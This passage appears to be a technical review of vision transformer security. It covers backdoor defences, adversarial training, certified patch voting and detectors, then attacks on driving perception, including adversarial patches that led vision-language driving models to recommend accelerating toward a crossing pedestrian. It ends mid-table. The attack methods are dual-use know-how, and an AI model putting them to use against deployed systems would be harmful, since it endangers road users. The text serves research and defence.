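A defender who trains the model can use the same test to clean the training data. Doan and colleagues trained on the poisoned data for 50 epochs, removed every image the test flagged, and trained again. Against a patch trigger, this lowered the attack's success rate on the ViT to chance level on both datasets, from 98.5% to 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.0% to 0.5% on TinyImageNet. Clean accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 86.46% to 85.57%.

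Liu and colleagues got very different results when they ran the detector on incoming images. Across four datasets, it caught at most 3.4% of BadNets images and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones. Flagging one image in ten at random would have caught more BadNets images.

Part of the disagreement may come from the limit on how many times an image's predicted class can change when patches are dropped before the image is flagged. Suppose the defender makes 20 copies of an image, each missing 6 of its 64 cells, and the trigger fits inside one cell. Each copy has a 9.4% chance of losing the trigger, and at least one of the 20 loses it 86% of the time. If clean images almost never change class, a single change is enough to flag the image. On a harder dataset, clean images might change class up to five times in 20, so the limit rises to five. An image whose prediction changes only when the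 trigger is missing would then exceed the limit about 1% of the time.

### Covering the most influential region

Subramanya and colleagues try to find the trigger in each image and hide it. They compute an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. For transformers, the map combines gradients with attention from all the layers. They then smooth the map, cover the highest-scoring region with a 30-by-30-pixel black square, and run the model again.

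They tested this on the hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears in the training images. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 |
| PatchConv (CNN with attention) | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| VGG16 (CNN) | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
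| ResNet50 (CNN) | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |

*BackdoorBench* offers a way to weigh the benefit against the cost. Its defence effectiveness rate (DER) is

$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})}{2}$$

where the two Δ terms are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, written as fractions. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Covering the influential region scores 0.71 on ViT-Base but 0.45 on ResNet50, where it did more harm than good. The maps for the CNNs came from a different method, Grad-CAM, which is coarse and mostly missed the trigger. The gap may therefore reflect the mapping method as well as the network.

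The defender also has to guess the size of the trigger. Covering worked best when the square was the same size as the trigger, but every size from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels lowered the attack success rate.

Subramanya and colleagues improved the defence by also dropping the tokens from the most influential region of each training image, so that the model learned to rely on more of the picture. The resulting ViT-Base had an attack success rate of 42.0% before covering and 8.0% after.

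Covering a square of the image did little against WaNet, which warps the whole image. The ASR fell from 41.8% to 36.0%, and to 39.6% when the square was placed at random. With about 500 test images, that difference could be due to chance.

### Ten triggers instead of one

PASTA's trigger is faint and leaves attention almost unchanged. It works in any image patch, so an attacker can put several copies in one image. Liu and colleagues tested PASTA and several older attacks against both ViT defences. The table gives their results as percentages, with ImageNet before the slash and a subset of ten ImageNet classes after it.

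| Attack | ASR after covering | Triggered images caught by dropping and shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0 / 11.8 | 0.0 / 0.6 |
| WaNet | 88.8 / 78.4 | 0.6 / 4.4 |
| BadViT | 98.4 / 52.0 | 0.0 / 35.4 |
| DBIA | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| PASTA, one fixed patch | 96.5 / 57.4 | 8.8 / 31.4 |
| PASTA, ten fixed patches | 100 / 100 | 0.2 / 1.8 |

Liu and colleagues say PASTA succeeds partly because it changes attention too little to reveal the trigger. The table gives this explanation little support, because BadViT and DBIA draw attention strongly yet survived covering on ImageNet at least as well as a single PASTA trigger.

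Using ten copies of the trigger made a much clearer difference. One black square cannot hide ten separate patches, and randomly dropping patches rarely removes them all. On CIFAR-10, dropping and shuffling patches caught 73.4% of images with one PASTA trigger in a fixed patch but only 4.0% of those with ten.

Blurring can weaken the faint trigger, however. A 5 by 5 pixel Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, lowered the ASR for ten triggers to 3.91% on the ten-class subset and hardly changed clean accuracy. A 3 by 3 filter left the ASR at 99.61%. On CIFAR-10, even the 5 by 5 filter left it at 71.77%, so blurring is not a dependable defence either.

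### Removing a known trigger's direction

Karayalçin and colleagues showed that a defender who knows the trigger can thoroughly remove a backdoor. Their method, described earlier, averages the differences between a model's internal values for triggered and clean images to get a direction *r*, then removes *r* from the weights.

The two versions of an image show the same object, so most of the object's contribution cancels and the trigger's remains. To choose one direction for the whole model, the researchers look for the layer where adding or subtracting *r* starts to switch the backdoor on or off most sharply.

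A repaired matrix, *W* − *rr*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*, writes nothing along *r* because *r* has length 1:

$$r^{\top}(W-rr^{\top}W)=r^{\top}W-(r^{\top}r)\,r^{\top}W=0$$

The repair doesn't change the part of *W*'s output that is perpendicular to *r*, which is consistent with the small loss in accuracy. After the repair, ASR averaged 6.7% across 33 models. It averaged 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on TinyImageNet, but 15.9% on CIFAR-100, where the blended trigger still worked. The repaired models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. The trigger may cause some of the remaining errors by distorting the image.

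This is a diagnosis rather than a defence because it requires the trigger, which a real defender doesn't know. A defender could try to reconstruct the trigger first, but Neural Cleanse's errors on ViTs suggest that reconstruction is unreliable.

### Detection from the weights alone

Karayalçin and colleagues also built a separate detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The final classifier of a ViT has a vector *c<sub>i</sub>* for each class *i*, and the class's score rises as the class token moves along that vector. A backdoor may create a shortcut, in which matrices in the early layers already write along the target class's vector. The detector looks for this in the first *n* layers by counting large values:

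$$s_i=\sum_{l\le n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\left\{\left|(c_i^{\top}W_l)_j\right|>t\right\}$$

where *t* is a threshold. It then compares the class with the highest count to the runner-up:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\sigma,t)}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the counts for all classes except the top one. If *Z* is above 3, the detector reports a backdoor that targets the top class. For example, with counts of 12 and 3 and a σ of 1.5, *Z* is 6.

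The check takes about a minute per model. It easily detects WaNet and BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image. SSBA, which hides a message in the pixels, is often a borderline case. The check fails completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN, the kind that covering and patch dropping handle best.

The result also depends on *n* and *t*. Many combinations expose WaNet, but fewer expose SSBA, and a defender with only one suspect model cannot tell which combination to use. Karayalçin and colleagues add that an attacker who controls training could evade the check fairly easily.

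### What each defence requires

| Method | Clean images | Knowledge of the trigger | Access to weights | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping and shuffling, incoming images | Under 1,000, to set limits | No | No | No |
| Dropping and shuffling, training data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Covering the influential region | No | Approximate size | Yes | Only for the improved version |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | Yes | No |
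| Removing the trigger's direction | Yes | Yes, exact | Yes | No |
| Weight-based detector | No | No | Yes | No |

A customer who can reach a model only through an online service can use just the first of these methods, since it requires only predictions. With 20 copies of each kind, every image would require 40 extra queries. Someone who downloads the model can also examine its weights, gradients and attention.

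A company that does its own training can filter the data or change the training procedure. Zhu and colleagues tested a change to the training procedure on three sizes of ViT, fine-tuning clean pretrained models on poisoned data. They note that such a model's ordinary knowledge is separate from the backdoor from the start, an advantage that the buyer of an already backdoored model lacks.

A defence can also be too slow to use. In Abad and colleagues' tests, three of the 15 defences did not always finish within ten hours.

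## What protects vision transformers against adversarial inputs?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, is the best-tested protection against small pixel changes, and it works about equally well for transformers and modern CNNs. Still, the best model in a recent leaderboard table misclassifies about 40% of ImageNet images under attack. Against adversarial patches, a vote over partial views of the image can guarantee that the patch won't change the answer, and ViTs can compute such votes with little computation. Secret extra tokens and attack detectors don't require retraining the model, but there is less evidence that they withstand an attacker who knows about them.

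### Training on the worst case

For each training image, adversarial training looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, describe this as a min-max problem. In the notation used earlier, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

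where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. An exact solution is out of reach, so the defender usually runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images before every weight update. A PGD step takes about as much computation as the update itself, so three steps make training roughly four times as expensive.

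Adversarial training penalises the steep slopes in the loss that make undefended models fail under perturbations of 4/255. In the earlier example, the correct label would keep a probability of 60% under that attack only if the slopes were about 12 times flatter.

### What transformers need

As described earlier, Bai and colleagues had to phase in the augmentation before adversarial training worked on DeiT-S. According to *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), Mo and colleagues used two other kinds of warm-up, randomly blocking the gradient through some attention blocks and removing the perturbation from some image patches.

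It also helps to start from a model that already classifies clean images well. Croce and Hein first trained several architectures in the ordinary way, because this improved their final accuracy on clean images, and then trained them adversarially for only 16 epochs.

A third aid is a convolutional stem, which replaces the ViT's linear embedding with several layers of small, overlapping filters. These layers shrink the image in stages to the same grid size the linear embedding would produce.

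A copy of the RobustBench leaderboard on PyPI, the Python package index, lists a ViT-B with such a stem at 76.30% clean accuracy and 54.66% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 68.38% and 34.40% for Mo and colleagues' ViT-B. The difference can't all be attributed to the stem, because the training differed too. The same table shows how much training can matter for Swin-B, with robust accuracy of 38.30% for Mo and colleagues' version and 56.16% for a later one.

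### Transformers and modern CNNs at 4/255

The table below gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for some of the ImageNet models in the PyPI copy. The first eight rows form four pairs, each with a transformer and a CNN from the same study.

| Model | Type | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Transformer | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.02 | 58.48 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 76.16 | 56.16 |
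| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 76.02 | 55.82 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Transformer | 76.30 | 54.66 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | CNN | 75.90 | 56.14 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | Transformer | 72.56 | 48.08 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | CNN | 72.72 | 49.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Older CNN | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | Older CNN | 76.52 | 0.00 |

Within each pair, robust accuracy differs by at most 1.5 percentage points. ConvNeXt is slightly behind Swin and slightly ahead of ViT, so neither transformers nor convolutional networks have a clear advantage. The best model in the full table is another Swin-L, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy.

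ResNet-50 is much less robust than ConvNeXt-T, partly because of its design. Croce and Hein changed its first layer to cut the image into separate patches and replaced its ordinary filters with depth-wise ones, which each process a single channel. After 100 epochs of adversarial training, the modified network had 44.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.7% for the unmodified ResNet-50 and 46.2% for ConvNeXt-T. A CNN can therefore make up much of the difference without attention.

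The leaderboard may understate what is possible because its newest model dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a one-billion-parameter model missing from the table reached 71.0% under AutoAttack.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses theoretically how adversarial training affects attention in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. When the perturbations are small, the model learns much as it would on clean data. Moderate perturbations cancel the updates that would make the model focus on the relevant tokens, so attention stays almost uniform and the model behaves like a linear one.

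A real ViT trained at 4/255 does not seem to lose its attention in this way. Croce and Hein found that the heads of an adversarially trained DeiT-S focused on different parts of the object, whereas those of an ordinary DeiT-S had sparse and similar attention maps.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared RobustBench's 30 ImageNet models with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. The robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, and only one had higher clean accuracy than its counterpart, by 0.39 points. The robust models' average robust accuracy was 46.7%.

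These averages allow a rough estimate of when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors are equally costly. Let *p* be the share of images that someone attacks. The robust model makes fewer errors in total if

$$46.7\,p>8.5\,(1-p)$$

which means that *p* must exceed about 15%. If errors under attack do far more harm than ordinary ones, the threshold is much lower.

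### Attackers who know the defence

An adversarially trained model's only defence is its weights, and AutoAttack uses all of them. The figures above therefore already measure robustness against an attacker who knows the whole defence, though a better attack could still lower them.

Robustness is less certain when a defence adds a new component. The component may block the gradients that a standard attack follows, making the model look robust even though the harmful perturbations still exist. An adaptive evaluation tests for this by redesigning the attack to account for the defence.

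MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained models, suppresses small variations of features around their average. With it, a large CNN's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from the 73.71% listed on RobustBench to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that computed gradients using a smooth substitute for the add-on then reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original model.

The ImageNet figures for MeanSparse also disagree. Bunzel reports 62.12% for a Swin-L with MeanSparse, but the copy on PyPI lists 58.92%, which is lower than the figure for the Swin-L without it in the table above. A tailored attack may explain the difference between the two MeanSparse figures too.

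### A vote that a small patch cannot overturn

A defender can sometimes prove that no adversarial patch attack will work. Sun and colleagues note that Salman and colleagues adapted one such method, derandomised smoothing, to ViTs. The model classifies many partial views of an image, such as single vertical strips with the rest hidden, and predicts the class that gets the most votes.

Suppose that the strips are *b* pixels wide and that one starts at each of the 224 pixel columns, wrapping round at the edge. A patch *m* pixels wide can appear in at most *m* + *b* − 1 of them. The other strips contain no altered pixels, so their votes stay exactly the same. In the worst case, every strip that the patch touches switches from the leading class to the runner-up. Each switch reduces the lead by two votes, so the result is safe if

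$$n_1-n_2>2\,(m+b-1)$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the vote counts of the leading class and the runner-up.

For example, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips of 19 pixels. If the leading class has 150 votes and the runner-up has 40, switching all 50 votes would make the result 100 to 90, so the prediction wouldn't change. If the votes are 140 to 60, the patch could make the result 90 to 110. An attack might still fail, but the prediction isn't guaranteed. Wider strips are easier to classify, but the patch touches more of them.

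The proof makes no assumption about the patch's pixel values, its position or what the attacker knows, so it covers every adaptive attacker limited to one patch of that width. The patch-dropping defence against backdoors offers no such guarantee.

ViTs suit this method because they can skip image patches that are completely hidden. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, and each remaining token still carries its position vector. A CNN's filters need a complete grid, so the hidden pixels must be filled with some value, such as black. The CNN then uses most of its computation on the blank area and may also respond to the artificial edge around the strip.

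A strip of 19 pixels touches two or three columns of the patch grid, so a ViT processes only 28 or 42 of its 196 image tokens to classify it. Classifying all 224 strips therefore takes about 35 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction on the complete image.

### Secret tokens

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, protect a public ViT without changing its weights. They add ten extra tokens *r* to the input and train only those, to maximise

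$$\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x_{\text{adv}}]),\,f(x)\big)$$

averaged over the training images. Here *f* gives the original model's features, and *x*<sub>adv</sub> is an attacked version of the image *x*. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second pulls the features of attacked images back towards the clean ones. Training needed only about 1,600 images.

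On the base-sized DINOv2 model, the tokens raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 0% to 50.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 83.4% to 83.1%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 0.9% to 46.4%. Larger models gained more. The PGD attack could change any colour value by up to 8/255, but a separate limit on image quality kept the root-mean-square change to about 2.6/255, so the attack was weaker than the 8/255 limit alone would allow.

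Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker knows the model's published weights. But the attacker computed every adversarial image without the secret tokens, so these are transfer attacks on the protected model. The results are relevant to a company that builds on a public ViT and faces attackers who have only the public version. They do not show what happens if the tokens leak. Pulfer and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens, which would take only about 200 short training steps, but they did not test this.

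### Detectors

A detector tries to recognise attacked images so that the system can reject them. ViTGuard, the detector by Sun and colleagues, hides a random half of the image patches and uses a second transformer to fill them in from the visible half. The ViT under protection then processes both the original and the reconstruction. One version of the detector measures how far the class token's attention to the image patches has changed:

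$$d(x,x')=\|\text{attn}_l(x)-\text{attn}_l(x')\|_2$$

where *x'* is the reconstruction and *l* is a chosen layer. The other version compares the class token's own vectors. A large distance suggests an attack, because filling in the hidden patches removes part of the perturbation.

Sun and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On TinyImageNet with a ViT-B/16, the attention version reached 0.995 against PGD and 0.994 against Patch-Fool. The class-token version reached 0.9999 against PGD but only 0.78 against Patch-Fool. The reconstruction took 2.4 milliseconds per image, 12 times as long as the classification.

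An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it and the classifier together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

Here *D* is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Sun and colleagues tested such an attack, built on Carlini and Wagner's (CW) attack, which keeps the total perturbation small. The table shows the percentage of images that fooled the classifier and escaped both versions of the detector.

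| Dataset | No detector | 1% of clean images rejected | 5% of clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.8 | 24.3 | 6.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 42.4 | 11.6 | 5.6 |

A test against an adaptive attack provides some evidence for ViTGuard, but the attack may not have been the strongest available. The ordinary CW attack had reduced the same kinds of model to below 0.3% accuracy, while the adaptive version fooled them on only about half of the images, even with no detector present. Sun and colleagues say the random masking hinders the attacker, but an attacker can often average gradients over many random masks. The adaptive test also did not include patch attacks.

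*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler detector, a single linear layer trained to separate the ViT's output features for clean and attacked images. It uses attention maps only to illustrate how attacks change the model's focus. Across six attacks and three ViTs, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.92 to 1. The paper states that the method withstands adaptive attacks but reports no test of this. Such a test is important because an attacker with the detector's weights can easily compute the gradient of a linear layer.

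### Protection against one kind of change

Each of these defences is designed for particular attacks and often protects less, or not at all, against others. Croce and Hein took models adversarially trained for ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and attacked them in other ways, including with perturbations limited by the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all changes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 1,000 ImageNet images.

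| Attack | DeiT-S | XCiT-S | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 (used in training) | 35.6 | 41.7 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| ℓ2, norm of 2 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| ℓ1, norm of 75 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Any 100 pixels | 24.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 16.4 |
| One 16 by 16 patch | 21.4 | 18.7 | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| Frame 2 pixels wide | 25.8 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 18.7 |

ConvNeXt-T was the most robust model against the attack used in training (ℓ∞ at 4/255), but DeiT-S did better against four of the other five attacks. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were almost equal under the training attack, but DeiT-S classified seven times as many images correctly under the ℓ1 attack. Testing with the training attack alone would have missed these differences.

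Cutting the image into patches seems to explain part of the transformers' advantage. When Croce and Hein made only this change to the first layer of a ResNet-50, robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, while accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations stayed near 28%.

The voting certificate weakens as an attack touches more strips. Two separate patches of the permitted width can touch up to 100 strips instead of 50, so the leading class must win by more than 200 of the 224 votes for the certificate to hold. A faint perturbation of the whole image touches every strip, so the certificate offers no guarantee against it.

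## What do these attacks do to a vehicle's perception?

In simulators, altered camera images have made driving models stall, leave the road or recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. Attacks on production cars have worked far less often. When researchers tried published traffic-sign attacks on four recent car models, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. An error in one image often has no later effect, because a car may combine images from several cameras, record the same object many times and keep a sign in memory once it has recognised it.

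### Where the transformers are

Transformers appear at several stages of a driving system. Detectors such as DETR find objects in a single image, and Attention-Fool's corner patch made one such detector miss nearly everything in view. A car also has to know where objects are in space, so newer detectors combine several cameras and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many build a bird's-eye view, a grid of features that maps the car's surroundings. End-to-end models turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Some of these are vision-language models, which can also describe the scene and explain a decision in words.

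In many of these systems, a CNN still processes the image first. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks two end-to-end models, TransFuser and SimLingo. TransFuser extracts features from camera images and lidar with two CNNs, then combines them with transformer layers. SimLingo, a vision-language model, passes the image straight to a ViT, so findings about plain ViTs apply more directly to it than to TransFuser.

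### Two detectors with the same CNN

*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras around a car. Two of them, DETR3D and BEVFormer, use the same type of CNN, a ResNet-101, followed by transformer layers. DETR3D represents each possible object by a query and collects image features for it directly. BEVFormer first uses attention to build a complete bird's-eye view, drawing on the views from earlier frames as well, and then searches it for objects.

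On unaltered images, BEVFormer was more accurate than DETR3D, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 37.0 compared with 34.7. Ten steps of PGD with a bound of only 1/255 reduced BEVFormer's mAP to 6.3, which was below DETR3D's and among the lowest of the camera-only detectors.

To find where the difference arose, Zhu and colleagues measured how much the attack changed the output of the ResNet-101 in each detector. The normalised error was 4.75 for DETR3D and 4.80 for BEVFormer, a negligible gap given the variation between samples. Since the attack disturbed the CNN features about equally in both, the later stages must have made the difference. In BEVFormer, the attack produced strong activity in empty parts of the bird's-eye view, and the detector reported objects there. The researchers suggest that a map of the whole space, most of it empty, gives an attacker more features to corrupt.

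The comparison doesn't prove that the map is the cause, because BEVFormer also uses earlier frames. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested BEVFormer with and without them, and it was less robust than DETR3D in both cases. The study used the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and speed. Averaged over several attacks and converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the NDS was 17.6 for DETR3D, 15.9 for BEVFormer with a single frame and 14.5 for BEVFormer with earlier frames.

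In this test, the attacker altered every frame, so errors built up in BEVFormer's stored features. Clean earlier frames reduced the damage to another detector, BEVDepth. When Xie and colleagues attacked only its current frame, it scored 21.4 with a clean earlier frame and 14.9 without one.

The two studies seem to disagree about bird's-eye-view detectors in general. Zhu and colleagues find them more vulnerable than other detectors, while Xie and colleagues find them more robust to attacks on an object's estimated position. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xie and colleagues count DETR3D as a bird's-eye-view model and Zhu and colleagues don't.

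The ranking of DETR3D and BEVFormer also depends on how often the attacker can change the pattern. The table gives the NDS for adversarial patches that are 5% of the size of each object's box. It includes FCOS3D, a detector without transformer layers.

| Patch | FCOS3D (CNN) | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 42.2 | 47.9 |
| New patch for each object in each frame | 16.2 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
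| One patch for each category of object | 22.2 | 29.5 | 35.9 |
| Same patch on an object throughout a scene | 20.6 | 28.3 | 35.0 |

A printed pattern on a vehicle can't change from frame to frame, so the attack in the last row is closest to a physical one. BEVFormer scored higher than DETR3D under that attack, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BEVFormer's use of earlier frames. But most of that lead existed before the attack. The patch lowered BEVFormer's score by 12.9 points and DETR3D's by 13.9.

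Neither study suggests that transformers make these detectors safer. Zhu and colleagues found that transformer layers helped with ordinary blur and noise but not with attacks. When Xie and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 in the BEVDet detector with Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, its average score under attack stayed at 10.7.

Lidar made a much larger difference. A single-step attack with a bound of 8/255 on the camera images lowered the NDS by 30.6 points for BEVFormer and by 10.0 for BEVFusion, which also uses lidar. But BEVFusion became more vulnerable when the attacker also altered the lidar data.

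### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

Researchers run closed-loop tests to see what a car would do, which a low detection score doesn't show. In these tests, the model's commands move the car and so determine the next camera image. Zeng and colleagues ran such tests with SimLingo in CARLA, a driving simulator.

Their attack, Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), alters an image through a generative model instead of adding noise to the pixels. It converts the camera image into the generator's compressed representation, changes that slightly and converts it back. Over 50 steps, the attacker adjusts the change to disturb the features *F* of the driving model's vision transformer. One part of the objective is

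$$\max\;\sum_k w_k\,\|F_k(x_{\text{adv}})-F_k(x)\|_2^2$$

where *k* runs over the tokens and the weight *w<sub>k</sub>* is larger for tokens that receive more attention. Another part gives triple weight to the lower 45% of the image, which usually shows the road.

Zeng and colleagues call the attack "gray-box" because it does not use the part of the model that plans the route. But it needs gradients from the vision transformer, and computing them normally requires the transformer's weights. An attacker could have those weights if the manufacturer built on a public model.

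The table gives results for SimLingo, averaged over ten routes, with an attack on one frame in ten. A car counts as blocked if it stands still for too long. NCF and DiffAttack are older attacks designed to look natural.

| Attack | Route completed (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Collisions | Blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 42.3 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 70 |
| PGD | 23.1 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 70 |
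| DiffAttack | 5.1 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 70 |
| NCF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| AFM | 17.3 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 60 |

NCF lowered route completion the most because the car never moved, which is much less dangerous than leaving the road at speed. AFM sent the car off the road most often. FGSM and PGD caused more collisions than AFM, but their changes were much easier to see.

AFM takes about 6.7 seconds to alter one image, which is far too slow for live video. Zeng and colleagues suggest inserting a few altered frames at critical moments or printing the pattern in advance, but their closed-loop results come from digital images in the simulator.

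Attack images made on SimLingo transferred poorly to TransFuser, causing a safety violation in its predicted path 12.8% of the time. In the other direction the rate was 46.7%, slightly below PGD's 50.7%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that any driving model with a transformer backbone remains highly susceptible, but the 12.8% rate is weak support for this. The results also can't show that transformers are the cause, because the study didn't test a model without one.

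### Roadside patches and vision-language models

Some attackers can only query public models and can't tell which one a car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues studied this situation in CARLA with three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD (*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They placed an adversarial patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk and optimised it to make a model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crossed. They computed each patch using about 6,000 queries to one model, then tested it on all three. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the tested model recommended the unsafe action.

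| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

The patch had a success rate of 58.3 to 72.1% on models the attacker had not designed it for. In a second scenario, a billboard patch meant to make the models recommend turning towards a motorway barrier had a success rate of 61.7 to 74.3%, again on models the attacker had not designed it for. Combining the predictions of several models lowered the success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points.

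Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders and describe OmniDrive, whose encoder differs more from the others, as partly isolated. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, because the patch made for LeapVAD worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and slightly better than on LeapVAD itself. They define the transfer rate as success on the new model divided by success on the original, which gives 72.1/71.7 = 1.01 from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, but they report 0.85.

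These results measure what the models recommended, not whether a car hit anyone. The comparison drives had no patch, so the study can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of any large, colourful advertisement. The patches also existed only in the simulator.

A newer attack alters the video itself. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) used a substitute model to compute faint perturbations, concentrated on moving regions to disrupt the connection between frames. On nuScenes videos, the perturbations changed the answers of two general-purpose models 83% and 96.5% of the time, and those of Dolphins, a model designed for driving, 47.1% of the time. The paper judged success by how many words the answers before and after the attack shared. Two correct descriptions can share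 few words, so these rates don't measure driving errors.

### Blurred and distorted images

An attacker may not need access to any model. In *AD²* (2026), Sahu, Hazra and colleagues simulated the effects of sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser, which blur the image, and of electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips. They also inserted faint "ghost" objects. The attacker had no access to the driving models, TransFuser and InterFuser, and the tests again took place in CARLA.

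The simulator's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

TransFuser scored 100 without an attack. With blur in every frame, it completed 65% of the route but committed so many violations that it scored 0.13. It scored 18 with blur in every fourth frame and 36 with blur in every eleventh. InterFuser, which has a separate safety controller that restricts its commands, scored 70 with blur in every eleventh frame. Without an attack, it scored 74 on the same route because it drove cautiously and ran out of time.

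The other two attacks gave erratic results. Strong electromagnetic interference in every frame stopped TransFuser almost immediately. With the same interference in every fourth frame, it got a perfect score, but with interference in every eleventh frame, it scored only 21.6. All these tests used a single 1,130-metre route, where one collision removes 35 to 50% of the score, so chance could explain much of the variation.

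Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But the test used the same three kinds of attack as the training data, and no attacker tried to evade the detector.

### Traffic signs and four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed attacks on four commercially available cars, which they call C1 to C4. The cars came from a list of five 2023 and 2024 models by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested.

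They chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector: RP₂, SIB and FTE. All three had transferred from one model to another in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. Against the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE were about as successful as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB was more successful.

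The cars' software was secret, so these were transfer attacks. The team computed each pattern on two public CNN detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed it. They drove each car past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the empty roof of a car park in bright sunshine. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car didn't display the sign before passing it, and an attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the car didn't display the limit as it passed.

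Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks, each computed on two detectors, gave 30 combinations.

| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign | Combinations that worked |
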